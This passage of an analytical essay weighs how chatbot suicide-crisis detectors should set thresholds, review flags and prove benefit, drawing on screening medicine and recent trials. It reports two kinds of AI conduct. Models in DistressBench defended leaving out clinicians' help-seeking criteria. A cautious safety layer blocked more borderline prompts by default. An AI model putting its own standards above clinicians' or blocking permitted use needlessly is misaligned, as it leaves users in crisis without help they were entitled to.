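The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in the 1970s for deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the units can be anything. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

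The values below are illustrative, with the harm of one unneeded helpline number set at 1.

| Response | H | B | Act above | Unneeded responses accepted for each needed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | 1 | 50 | 2% | 50 |
| Message to a relative | 20 | 100 | 17% | 5 |
| Police visit | 100 | 100 | 50% | 1 |

B, the benefit of responding to a real crisis, is smaller than the harm of the crisis, because no response removes all of that harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* illustrates this with made-up values for harm: 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, and 5 for an unneeded intervention. The benefit of intervening is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. If a response does nothing for people in crisis, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, however good the detector is.

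The same values can be used to compare whole systems. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which scores a test by its "net benefit". *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula, where w is the odds at the threshold, equal to H ÷ B:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The formula multiplies the number of false alarms by w and subtracts the result from the number of true flags. For a message to a relative, w is 0.2, so five false alarms cancel one true flag. The table applies the formula to one million users at 0.15% prevalence, using the two filters' results on Verily's messages.

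| Who gets the response | Helpline number | Message to a relative | Police visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | −18,470 | −198,200 | −997,000 |
| Everyone Verily's filter flags | 1,325 | −113 | −6,503 |
| Everyone OpenAI's filter flags | 609 | 429 | −370 |

For helpline numbers, Verily's filter does more than twice as much good as OpenAI's. For messages to relatives, Verily's filter is slightly worse than doing nothing, and OpenAI's does better even though it misses most crises. Neither filter is good enough to justify sending the police. A company that used one threshold for all three responses would have to either withhold helpline numbers from many people in crisis or alarm many families needlessly.

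A company can also lower H instead of improving the detector. Weber and colleagues propose an "emergency mode", in which a cautious detector runs separately from the chatbot and the conversation continues under tighter safety rules. Ash already does something like this. When its classifier confirms a risk, the user sees a banner and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns, but Ash can still hold an ordinary therapeutic conversation if that suits the user better. A false alarm then does the user very little harm, so the threshold can be low.

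### Why the average PPV is a poor guide

In the main illustrative example, about 16% of the flags from Verily's filter are correct, just under the 17% threshold for messaging a relative. But the 16% is an average over very different cases, so it doesn't rule out messaging a relative in some of them.

Suppose that among 1,000 flags, 150 come from users who say plainly that they plan to kill themselves tonight, and 90% of these are true crises. The other 850 come from vaguer remarks, and about 3% of these are true crises. The total is about 160 true crises (135 + 25), or 16% of all flags. By the values above, messaging relatives in all 1,000 cases would do slightly more harm than good. Messaging them only in the 150 clear cases would reach 135 people in crisis and cause 15 false alarms. All 1,000 users should still see a helpline number, because even the vague cases are above the 2% threshold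 for showing one.

Relying on the average probability can also lead a company to intervene too much. If the clear cases made up a third of the flags, the average would be above 30%, and the company might message the relatives of every flagged user, including those with a 3% chance of being in crisis. The company should base its response to each user on that user's own probability.

This requires well-calibrated probabilities. For example, about 20% of the cases a detector rates at 20% should turn out to be crises. A detector can rank people well and still be miscalibrated. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the statistics of net benefit, describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. The model that ranked men better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated.

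Poor calibration is especially likely when developers tune a detector on test sets full of crises. If half of the messages in the test set are crises, a score of 90% means that the evidence has raised the odds of a crisis from 1:1 to 9:1. For a random user, whose starting odds are 1:666, the same evidence raises the odds to 9:666. That is a probability of about 1.3%, too low to justify even a helpline number under the illustrative values. Even if the detector is excellent, the company has to convert its scores before comparing them with any of these thresholds.

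### Adding a second check

A second check on flagged users can raise the probability enough to justify a stronger response. In the example of one million users, Verily's filter produces 1,485 true flags and 7,988 false alarms. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true crises and correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms:

- True flags that remain: 1,485 × 0.90 = 1,337
- False alarms that remain: 7,988 × 0.05 = 399

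The PPV rises from 16% to 77%. Overall sensitivity falls from 99% to 89%, because both checks now have to flag a crisis (0.99 × 0.90).

The second check raises the net benefit of messaging a relative from −113 to 1,257. It raises the net benefit of giving a helpline number only from 1,325 to 1,329, before subtracting the burden of the check itself. It also brings the figure for sending police above zero, but this is not a good reason to send them. The calculations target a crisis of any kind, whereas a police visit makes sense only if someone is in immediate danger, which is much rarer.

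A check is only worth making when its result could change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above the "test-treatment" threshold.

The same reasoning applies to human review. Suppose a user loses as much from having a stranger read their messages as from seeing an unneeded helpline number, and the reviewer is as accurate as the second check above.

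| Response | Do nothing below | Review between | Act without review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | 2% | Never | 2% |
| Message to a relative | 2% | 2% and 62% | 62% |
| Police visit | 6% | 6% and 90% | 90% |

With these values, reviewing a flag before showing a helpline number is never worthwhile, so the number should appear at once. Review makes sense over a wide range of probabilities before contacting relatives, and over an even wider range before contacting the police. A sensible system would immediately show the helpline number to a user with a 10% chance of being in crisis, while a reviewer considered whether to contact anybody. For very clear cases, OpenAI is more cautious than the table suggests, since it reviews every Trusted Contact notice before sending it. This takes some time but guards against badly calibrated scores.

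This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both read the same words. Suppose the second check passes 40% of the filter's false alarms instead of 5%, and keeps 98% of the true crises because the filter has already picked out the obvious ones. The PPV is then only 31%, though sensitivity stays at 97%. In the extreme case where the second check always agrees with the filter, the PPV stays at the filter's 16%.

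The language models in *aipsy-judge* mostly agreed on whether a crisis was present, and much of this agreement must come from the models being right. But agreement alone can't show how often they are both wrong about the same case, which determines how much a second model adds. A company could measure this by having clinicians read a sample of the cases that both models flagged.

A second check is more independent if it uses different evidence. It could read the rest of the conversation, but Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, found that models do significantly worse on conversations than on single texts because they struggle to keep track of risk as the context changes. Asking the user directly is probably better, because someone quoting a song lyric can say so, and rereading the lyric wouldn't reveal that.

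### Paying for human review

*aipsy-judge* compares its crisis flag to a smoke alarm, because "a false positive costs a human a second look" while a missed crisis could lead to a death. This is a good argument for a low threshold when a flag leads only to human review, but it depends on having enough people to review the flags.

At ChatGPT's scale, there would not be enough reviewers to check every flag. At five minutes per case, instead of the one minute assumed earlier, reviewing the 7.6 million weekly flags from Verily's filter would take nearly 16,000 full-time reviewers. A team of 50 could review 24,000 cases a week, or roughly one flag in 316.

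OpenAI's small team for Trusted Contact has a much lighter load, because it handles only cases from adults who have nominated a contact. If 1% of users had done so and the filter flagged them at the same rate, there would be about 76,000 cases a week, enough work for 160 reviewers. So the team must be larger than "small" suggests, or few people have enrolled, or the threshold for sending a case to review is much stricter than Verily's. The last seems most likely, since OpenAI limits review to signs of "a serious safety concern".

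The target of finishing each review in under an hour raises the cost because flags don't arrive evenly. A team that can review 100 cases an hour and receives 90 on average would keep up on most days. But if 150 an hour arrived for three hours one night, 150 cases would be waiting by the end, and the newest would wait an hour and a half. To meet the target on busy nights, the company has to pay for reviewers who have little to do on quiet ones, or raise the threshold when the queue grows. If it raises the threshold, a user's chance of getting help will depend partly on how many other people are in distress that evening.

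Reviewers may also become less accurate as false alarms increase. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, a review of the field, warns of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who get too many false positives. If tired reviewers confirmed only 70% of the true crises they saw instead of 90%, overall sensitivity in the example would drop from 89% to 69%. A stricter first filter could then catch more people overall than a lenient one, because reviewers would still be paying attention.

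### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

The values of H and B used so far are hypothetical. Health economists have estimated real ones for suicide prevention in clinics, and the resulting thresholds are surprisingly low.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) simulated American adults who have a family doctor. Once a year in the simulation, a computer model identifies those at high risk of a suicide attempt. These patients have a short assessment, followed by either a safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it gained a year of life in full health for no more than $150,000.

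| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Healthcare cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The phone calls would be worth the money even if fewer than 1 in 100 of the people who got them would otherwise have attempted suicide that year. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already act on risks this small. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke passes a threshold between 0.6% and 2%.

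Their results also follow the H ÷ (H + B) rule. Halving or doubling the suicide risk of the whole population left the required PPV for calls almost unchanged, at 0.77% to 0.81%, because the value of calling someone at a given risk does not depend on how many others share that risk. Halving the effect of the calls doubled the required PPV to 1.6%. But the required sensitivity was 34% in the low-risk population and 8% in the high-risk one, so a sensitivity target copied from one group of users to another could be badly wrong.

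Existing models based on medical records pass these tests. At 95% specificity, three of them detected between 26% and 48% of cases, and the PPVs reported for attempts were 2% to 6%. This is strong evidence against the argument that a PPV of 1% makes suicide prediction useless. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites a similar result from England, where using the OxMIS tool to give closer care to people with severe mental illness and a suicide risk above 1% could save money and slightly improve health. These findings are in tension with NICE's advice not to use such tools to decide who gets treatment.

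The low percentages are less relevant to chatbot companies than they appear. The assumed benefits come mainly from trials with emergency department patients, many of whom had just attempted suicide. Nobody had yet tested the programmes on people identified by a computer, so Ross and colleagues recommended pilot studies rather than a large rollout. The programmes also had trained staff call each patient, nearly four times on average over six months. Showing a phone number on a screen costs much less but is probably much less effective.

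The harms are different too. In this model, a false alarm costs money and takes up the patient's time, about two hours for the assessment and phone calls or more than 24 hours for the assessment and CBT. The researchers left out stigma because they had no data on it. Patients see a doctor who already holds their records, whereas a message to a relative reveals something the user may have told nobody else. A threshold near 1% might be right for offering a phone call that the user can decline, but it would be hard to defend for messaging a relative.

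### Weighing a death against annoyance

Many people will object that death and annoyance can't be measured on the same scale. To them, the formula is falsely precise or even offensive, and a company should catch every crisis it can. Statisticians accept part of this objection. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, says that in most applications the gain from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are impossible to measure.

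But a company that acts at all has to act at some threshold, and every threshold implies an exchange rate between needless and needed interventions. Messaging relatives at 17% means accepting up to five needless messages for each needed one. If a death outweighed any amount of lesser harm, B would be infinite, the threshold would be zero, and police would have to visit every user. Nobody wants that, so everyone already accepts some exchange rate.

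The choice of threshold also depends on how many false alarms come with each death prevented. In the earlier illustration, at most 1 in 780 users who wrote explicitly about suicide would die within the week. If a response prevented 17% of those deaths, the same proportion by which the follow-up calls reduced attempts, it would take about 4,600 true flags to prevent one death. At a PPV of 16%, those would come with about 25,000 false alarms. Preventing a death seems well worth showing 25,000 unneeded helpline numbers. It is much less clear that it is worth wrongly telling 25,000 families that someone they love may be suicidal. This calculation leaves out other benefits, since a response may also comfort thousands of people who would have survived anyway.

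A philosopher might reply that small harms to many people never add up to something as bad as a death. If so, that is a good reason to ignore mild irritation when setting the threshold for a banner. It doesn't settle the harder cases, where intervening can also put lives at risk. A police visit can end in violence, and users who learn to hide their thoughts may die in crises that nobody detects.

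People don't have to agree on an exact threshold to choose the same filter. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, which shows where the best choice changes. In the example of one million users, Verily's filter is better for any response with a threshold below about 11%, and OpenAI's is better from there up to about 39%. Above that, doing nothing is better than using either filter. Someone who would show a helpline number at 1% and someone who would wait until 8% should therefore both choose Verily's.

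It matters who picks the values. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a safety layer for mental health chatbots, designed with clinicians' help, that took the cautious option whenever it was unsure. A revision of the rules and prompts raised the share of borderline test prompts that ended in a block from 6% to 16%, in large part because of this default. The clinicians kept the default after the research team showed them this increase. Their choice was informed and deserves respect, but clinicians see the results of missed crises in their work and seldom meet people who were blocked needlessly. Users might choose differently from clinicians and from one another. Someone with a supportive sister has a much lower H for a family notice than someone whose family is the problem. Adults who sign up for Trusted Contact already decide who should hear about a crisis, and OpenAI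 could also let them decide how sure it must be before it sends the message.

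## Whether being flagged leads to help

Even an accurate flag does no good if the response to it doesn't help the person in crisis. Screening for lung cancer had the same problem. By the 1960s, mass chest X-rays could find tumours before patients noticed symptoms, but in at least one survey, patients whose tumours were found this way had little or no better chance of survival than those who saw a doctor because they felt ill. No treatment at the time made early detection worthwhile.

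### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

The lung cancer example appears in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a 1968 report for the World Health Organization. Its authors were Max Wilson, a medical officer at Britain's Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Their ten principles are still the usual starting point for deciding whether to screen. In shortened form, they are:

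1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. There is an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a recognisable early stage.
5. There is a suitable test.
6. The public finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the condition develops.
8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is in proportion to other medical spending.
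10. Screening continues over time and is not a single campaign.

Accuracy comes under the fifth principle, and a perfectly accurate test could still fail most of the others. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traced many of the principles to American lists from the 1950s. All the main lists shared four requirements: a treatment, the facilities to provide it, a suitable test and public acceptance.

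A screening program can't be judged by counting how many of the principles it meets. In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues reviewed more than 50 later lists of criteria, most of which overlapped with the original ten. They also reported complaints that the criteria are too vague to apply consistently.

None of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles explicitly requires benefit to exceed harm, although the two worried a good deal about harming people who needed no treatment. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises on screening in Britain, does require it. Its *Criteria for a population screening programme* also asks for high-quality randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces death or illness. Screening has to meet a higher standard than many other kinds of care because, as UK NSC (2026) explains, most of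 the people tested feel well and will never develop the condition.

Crisis detection in chatbots easily meets some of the criteria for screening, because suicide is an important health problem and testing is continuous. It may not meet the criteria that require an accepted treatment, enough capacity to deliver it, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and more benefit than harm.

Wilson and Jungner thought doctors had an ethical duty to offer the accepted treatment to a patient with declared disease, whether or not anyone had proved that it worked. By the same reasoning, when a user writes that they want to die, a chatbot doesn't need a trial before it responds with care and a helpline number. The case for requiring evidence is much stronger when a company searches everyone's messages for hidden risk and then contacts other people about it.

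### What medicine found about screening for suicide risk

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that judges whether preventive care does more good than harm. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) recommends screening all adults for depression but finds too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. *American Family Physician* reprinted this conclusion in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (March 2026). The task force's *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* also finds too little evidence to recommend for or against suicide risk screening, but recommends depression screening from age 12.

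Depression screening has much better evidence of benefit than suicide screening, and accuracy explains little of the difference. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. Most of the suicide questionnaires that the task force reviewed exceeded 80% on both measures for at least one cut-off, though the evidence on them was thinner. In eight trials with about 10,000 people, depression screening programmes cut the odds of being depressed about six months later by 40%. Most of those programmes also helped manage patients' care, so the questionnaire was only part of what worked.

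The task force found one trial of screening for suicide risk, with 443 patients who had already screened positive for depression. After two weeks, suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between patients screened for suicide risk and those who were not. There was one suicide attempt in the trial, far too few to show whether screening prevents attempts.

Trials of programmes for people found to be at risk were also disappointing. The task force combined 12 trials with 14,573 participants and estimated that suicide prevention programmes reduced the odds of an attempt by 6% (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.22). The interval is wide enough that the programmes might have cut the odds by 27% or raised them by 22%.

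This weakens the argument that a very low PPV is good enough. Ross and colleagues assumed that follow-up calls would reduce attempts by 17%, which made the calls worth paying for at a PPV of 0.8%. If the true reduction were 6%, the required PPV would be about 2.3%.

The task force's statement covers adults with no recognised signs of suicide risk, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who has just described a plan to a chatbot. "Insufficient evidence" also doesn't mean that screening fails, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs recommends universal screening for veterans.

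ED-SAFE, a study in eight American emergency departments, comes closer to separating the effect of finding people at risk from the effect of helping them. The departments first provided usual care, then screened every patient, then added an intervention to the screening. The intervention gave patients at risk a further assessment by a doctor, a safety plan and a series of phone calls over the following year. Miller and colleagues reported the results in 2017 for 1,376 patients who had recently attempted suicide or thought about it.

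| Phase | Patients followed | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% |
| Screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% |

Universal screening roughly doubled the share of emergency patients in whom staff detected suicide risk, but attempts barely changed until the hospitals added the intervention. The evidence for the intervention is encouraging but not conclusive. The phases were not randomised, so something else may have improved over the same years, and the raw counts alone do not quite rule out chance.

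An intervention can also make things worse. Simon and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2022) randomly assigned 18,882 adult outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 to three groups. One group received usual care. The second was also offered care management, in which staff contacted them regularly to check their risk and help them stay in treatment. The third was offered online training, with some support from a coach, in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who harm themselves.

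| Group | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3.10% | – |
| Care management | 3.27% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Online skills training | 3.92% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

A hazard ratio of 1.29 means that people offered the training harmed themselves at a 29% higher rate than people in usual care. That amounts to about 8 more people per 1,000 over 18 months. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the true harm could be tiny, and nobody knows why the offer would have caused it.

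The online training is far more like what a chatbot can offer cheaply than like a year of phone calls. Showing a helpline number is a much smaller step than enrolling someone in a course, and may well be harmless. But a company that adds self-help exercises to its crisis banner can't assume the exercises will do no harm.

### The Sona study

The most detailed account of what happens after a chatbot flags someone comes from the Sona study by Glasner and colleagues. They recruited American adults through paid research platforms and asked participants how often in the past two weeks they had thought about hurting themselves or being better off dead. Any answer other than "not at all" sent an alert to a team of trained counsellors, and the app immediately showed crisis resources. A counsellor then phoned the participant to ask further questions and, if needed, make a safety plan.

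In the first phase, in April, the researchers relied on the questionnaire alone. In the second, in July, they recruited only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. They also added a classifier to check each finished conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts, and let counsellors contact people by text message.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
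| Positive on the first questionnaire | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
| People with at least one alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed a clinical assessment | 22 | 53 |
| Acute risk found | 0 | 1 |

The speed is impressive, although Glasner and colleagues could calculate it for only 91 of the 284 alerts in the second phase. The system worked very well as an alarm. It delivered every alert, and staff documented every attempt at contact.

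Most of the people flagged never spoke to a counsellor. Over the two phases, 253 people triggered alerts, and staff reached 98 of them. In the second phase, 15 people completed a safety plan, or about 9% of those with an alert. In the first phase, 56 people received resources by email after not answering the phone, and only two replied. Text messages were more effective, accounting for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in the second phase.

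The one acute case best illustrates the problem. The participant triggered an alert at the start of the study, but counsellors could not reach them by phone, email or text. Thirty days later, a second questionnaire triggered another alert. This time the participant answered a text message, and the exchange led to the police visit described earlier.

That case was one of 71 complete assessments in the second phase (1.4%, 95% confidence interval 0.04% to 7.6%). This rate is weak evidence about the people who never answered. Some may have been fine and annoyed by the calls, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that others may have been avoiding them.

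Of the 155 people whom staff never reached, 103 had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, after an alert, 990 in total. Sona could have asked them some of the counsellors' questions, or whether a text would be easier than a call. Glasner and colleagues raise the idea of screening within the chatbot but say it needs testing first.

Capacity was also a problem outside working hours. In the second phase, counsellors were available 24 hours a day but only five days a week. The researchers could schedule the questionnaires around those hours, so just 3 of 234 questionnaire alerts came at the weekend, but they couldn't schedule conversations, and 8 of 50 conversational alerts came when the team was off duty.

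The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the calls helped. Among people who screened positive at the start and answered the questionnaire again after 30 days, 47% in the first phase and 54% in the second no longer reported suicidal thoughts. We would expect some improvement without any calls, because suicidal thoughts often pass and people are more likely to screen positive when they feel worse than usual. About four in ten of those who screened positive did not complete the second questionnaire.

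Sona's participants were also easier to help than most chatbot users. They had consented to a study, provided contact details and mostly had jobs. A trained team reached at most 42% of them, so a general-purpose chatbot with only a user's email address will probably reach a far smaller share of its users.

### What chatbots do after recognising a crisis

Most chatbots have no counsellors, so the help has to come from their replies. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond appropriately once they have recognised a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should do, and these experts revised it. A panel of three language models then graded the replies of 25 models.

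Models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 of the graded conversations. In 35.3% of these, the reply left out at least one action the clinicians wanted for connecting the user to help, such as naming the right crisis service. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

The 35.3% figure overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the incomplete conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, while 5.5% offered none. If the same share applies to the full 35.3%, about 2% of the conversations with a recognised crisis offered no route to human help. More often, the advice was generic or incomplete. In 21% of the longer conversations they read, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of the last reply, the only one scored. Those users may not have needed it repeated.

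The median model met only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, compared with 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content. Scores also hardly changed with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. The conversations were invented, and Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall view of a reply. Still, a company that tests only for harmful content would miss most of these weaknesses.

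In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, nearly every first reply referred the user to a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed only after the user declined. Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through almost none of the ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through nearly all of them.

Neither frequent referrals nor rare ones look like good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, despite its many referrals. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe but rarely mentioned outside help again. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Suicide prevention courses teach volunteers to do the opposite, which is to find out what is stopping the person from getting help and work through it with them. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user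 to seek help, 173 (2.0%) asked about such obstacles.

It makes sense for a chatbot to respond more firmly when the danger is greater, but the chatbots tested did so only in part. They kept referring the user to help through an average of 1.26 more refusals when the user intended to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. The choice of chatbot made a much bigger difference. In all five product lines tested in two versions, the newer version persisted less. Perhaps the developers concluded that repeated referrals drive people away, but nobody has shown which approach leads more users to get help.

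Wilson and Jungner's eighth principle, an agreed policy on whom to treat, is still unmet. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI companies had not agreed on what an appropriate response is, when to bring in a person or how to measure whether either works. DistressBench suggests that the models' standards differ from the clinicians'. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion they had failed, the models usually recognized this but still preferred their own reply. For criteria about connecting users to help, 39% of their explanations explicitly defended the omission. The clinicians may not have been right every time, since a different suggestion may be better for a user who has declined a helpline.

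### From a referral to a call

Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call a helpline when a search engine shows them crisis information, and Ajmani and colleagues cite research that found such notices largely ineffective at getting people to call. Programmes that encourage people to seek help tend to improve their attitudes without changing what they do. People with more severe symptoms are often the least willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

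The closest evidence on chatbot banners is a randomised trial on Koko, a nonprofit that then ran a peer-support app and now supplies the safety plan in Claude's banner. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested. Many of the others said they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

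The app gave a random half of the users a short exercise that addressed obstacles like these. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, those who received the exercise were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. Only 41% answered, and their use of services was self-reported. This is still randomised evidence that talking about obstacles can increase the use of crisis services. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots almost never ask about these obstacles.

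People who do call a helpline seem to benefit. Ajmani and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of the American 988 line by Gould and colleagues, who interviewed suicidal callers after their calls. Most said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have survived without the call, and satisfied callers may have been more willing to be interviewed. But so many callers are unlikely to be entirely wrong about what helped them.

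A referral therefore helps only if several things happen in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 99% of people in crisis, 5% of those flagged call a helpline, and the call helps 60% of callers. The share of people in crisis who benefit is:

0.99 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 3.0%

If the system's sensitivity were 90%, the share would fall to 2.7%. If sensitivity stayed the same but 10% called instead of 5%, the share would rise to 5.9%. With numbers close to these, a company would help far more people by improving what happens after the flag than by detecting the last few missed crises.

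This calculation leaves out some of the benefit, because helplines are not the only source of help. About 60% of respondents in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues said they had done something constructive after talking to a chatbot in a crisis. The reply itself may also calm some people. These benefits depend on the conversation, so giving a better phone number would do little to increase them.

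More calls would also require more people to answer them. In the earlier example, Verily's filter flagged 7.58 million ChatGPT users a week. If one in 20 called a helpline, helplines would receive about 380,000 calls a week, many of which could come from people who were not in crisis. A chatbot company can increase this demand overnight by changing a threshold, without employing anyone to answer the calls. The UK NSC expects adequate staff and facilities to be in place before a screening programme begins.

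### What California counts

California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, was an early attempt to regulate how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Since January 2026, companies offering these chatbots have needed a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include giving users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

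From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information about users. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the office will publish data from the reports.

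Publishing the procedures should be useful, since outsiders know little about them. The number of referrals can show whether a company is doing anything at all. A company that reported none from a popular companion app would clearly have a problem.

The number of notices a company reports is also almost impossible to interpret. In Nepal and colleagues' scripts, one chatbot refers the user once, while another refers the same user through ten refusals. If each referral counted as a notice, the second chatbot's company would report about ten times as many. In the Verily example, halving the false alarm rate would cut the number of flagged users by 42% without withdrawing help from anyone in crisis. A regulator who saw only the totals might think the company had become less careful.

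The number of crisis banners shown could fall because users have learned to hide their thoughts, or rise because the company has gained users. It doesn't measure whether users then called a crisis line, talked to a friend or attempted suicide. If regulators or journalists start treating a high count as a sign of safety, companies will have a reason to show more banners, whether or not the banners help anyone.

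A more informative report would give the number of users who received a referral as well as the number of notices, and the share of those users who followed the link or later said they had contacted someone. It would be easy to ask them the next day. These figures still wouldn't show what the referrals had achieved, because people who seek help after a referral might have sought it anyway.

### A trial that would measure benefit

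Only a comparison between similar groups can show whether the response to a flag helps. The UK NSC's *Evidence review criteria* recognise that randomised trials may be impractical or unethical in some high-risk groups but still expect them wherever they are feasible. They are feasible here because researchers can give everyone the current response, including a helpline number, and test whether adding further support for some of them works better.

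| Group | What a flagged user receives |
|---|---|
| Current response | A supportive reply and a helpline number |
| Help with the next step | The same, plus questions about what makes it hard to seek help and a plan for contacting one person |
| Follow-up | The same as the first group, plus a message the next day offering a call from a counsellor |

Users would consent in advance, while they were well, because someone in crisis can't properly weigh the decision. The company would randomly assign each user to a group when they were first flagged. Researchers would compare everyone in each group, including people who ignored the offer, because excluding them would make an unpopular response look better than it is.

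The main outcome should be self-harm and suicide attempts, with suicidal thoughts and contact with services as additional measures. The trial should also record harms, including distress, unwanted police visits, family conflict and users no longer mentioning how they feel. Given the result for online skills training, an independent committee should be able to stop any arm that appears to make people worse.

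The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who harm themselves in the two groups. If p₁ is 3%, close to the usual-care rate in Simon and colleagues' trial, and the better response reduces it by 17%, then p₂ is 2.49% and a trial would need about 16,000 people per group. If only 16% of flagged users were in crisis and the others had no risk, both rates would be about one-sixth as high, and each group would need about 103,000 people.

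A health system would struggle to recruit that many people. OpenAI could in principle find them within days, because three groups of 103,000 are about 4% of one week's flags in the Verily example. The number would have to be higher to allow for users who decline and for comparisons among three groups, but a company with a billion users could probably still recruit enough.

Finding out what happened to people afterwards is harder. In the Koko trial, more than half of the participants did not answer a follow-up survey a few hours later, and people who have attempted suicide may be especially unlikely to reply. Researchers could recruit some participants through health systems and ask permission to link their chatbot accounts to their medical records. They could then count hospital visits and deaths without relying on replies. This would require strict privacy rules, and the people who agreed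 might not be typical. Helplines could also provide a different link for each group, which would show how many people in each group made contact without identifying them.

A trial that compares responses to a flag can't test the whole programme, because everyone in it has already been flagged. OpenAI could test the whole Trusted Contact programme by inviting a random half of eligible adults to set it up, then comparing everyone it invited, whether or not they accepted, with everyone it didn't invite. Comparing people who chose the feature with people who didn't would be misleading, since someone who has a friend to nominate is probably safer to begin with.

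Wilson and Jungner warned that the longer a trial of a treatment is delayed, the harder it becomes to run, because withholding the treatment seems unethical once it is normal practice, even if nobody has shown that it works. Helpline referrals, which California now requires, have already reached this point. Notices to relatives are recent enough that a company could still compare users with and without them.

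## The prevention paradox and when it applies

A response to a flag can only help users the system has flagged. If the system never flags most of the users who die by suicide, even an excellent response would not prevent most of the deaths, and a company might do more good by changing how its chatbot treats everybody. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the classic version of this argument about heart disease. The argument is good, but it depends on how risk is distributed across a population, and nobody has published that distribution for chatbot users.

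### Rose's argument

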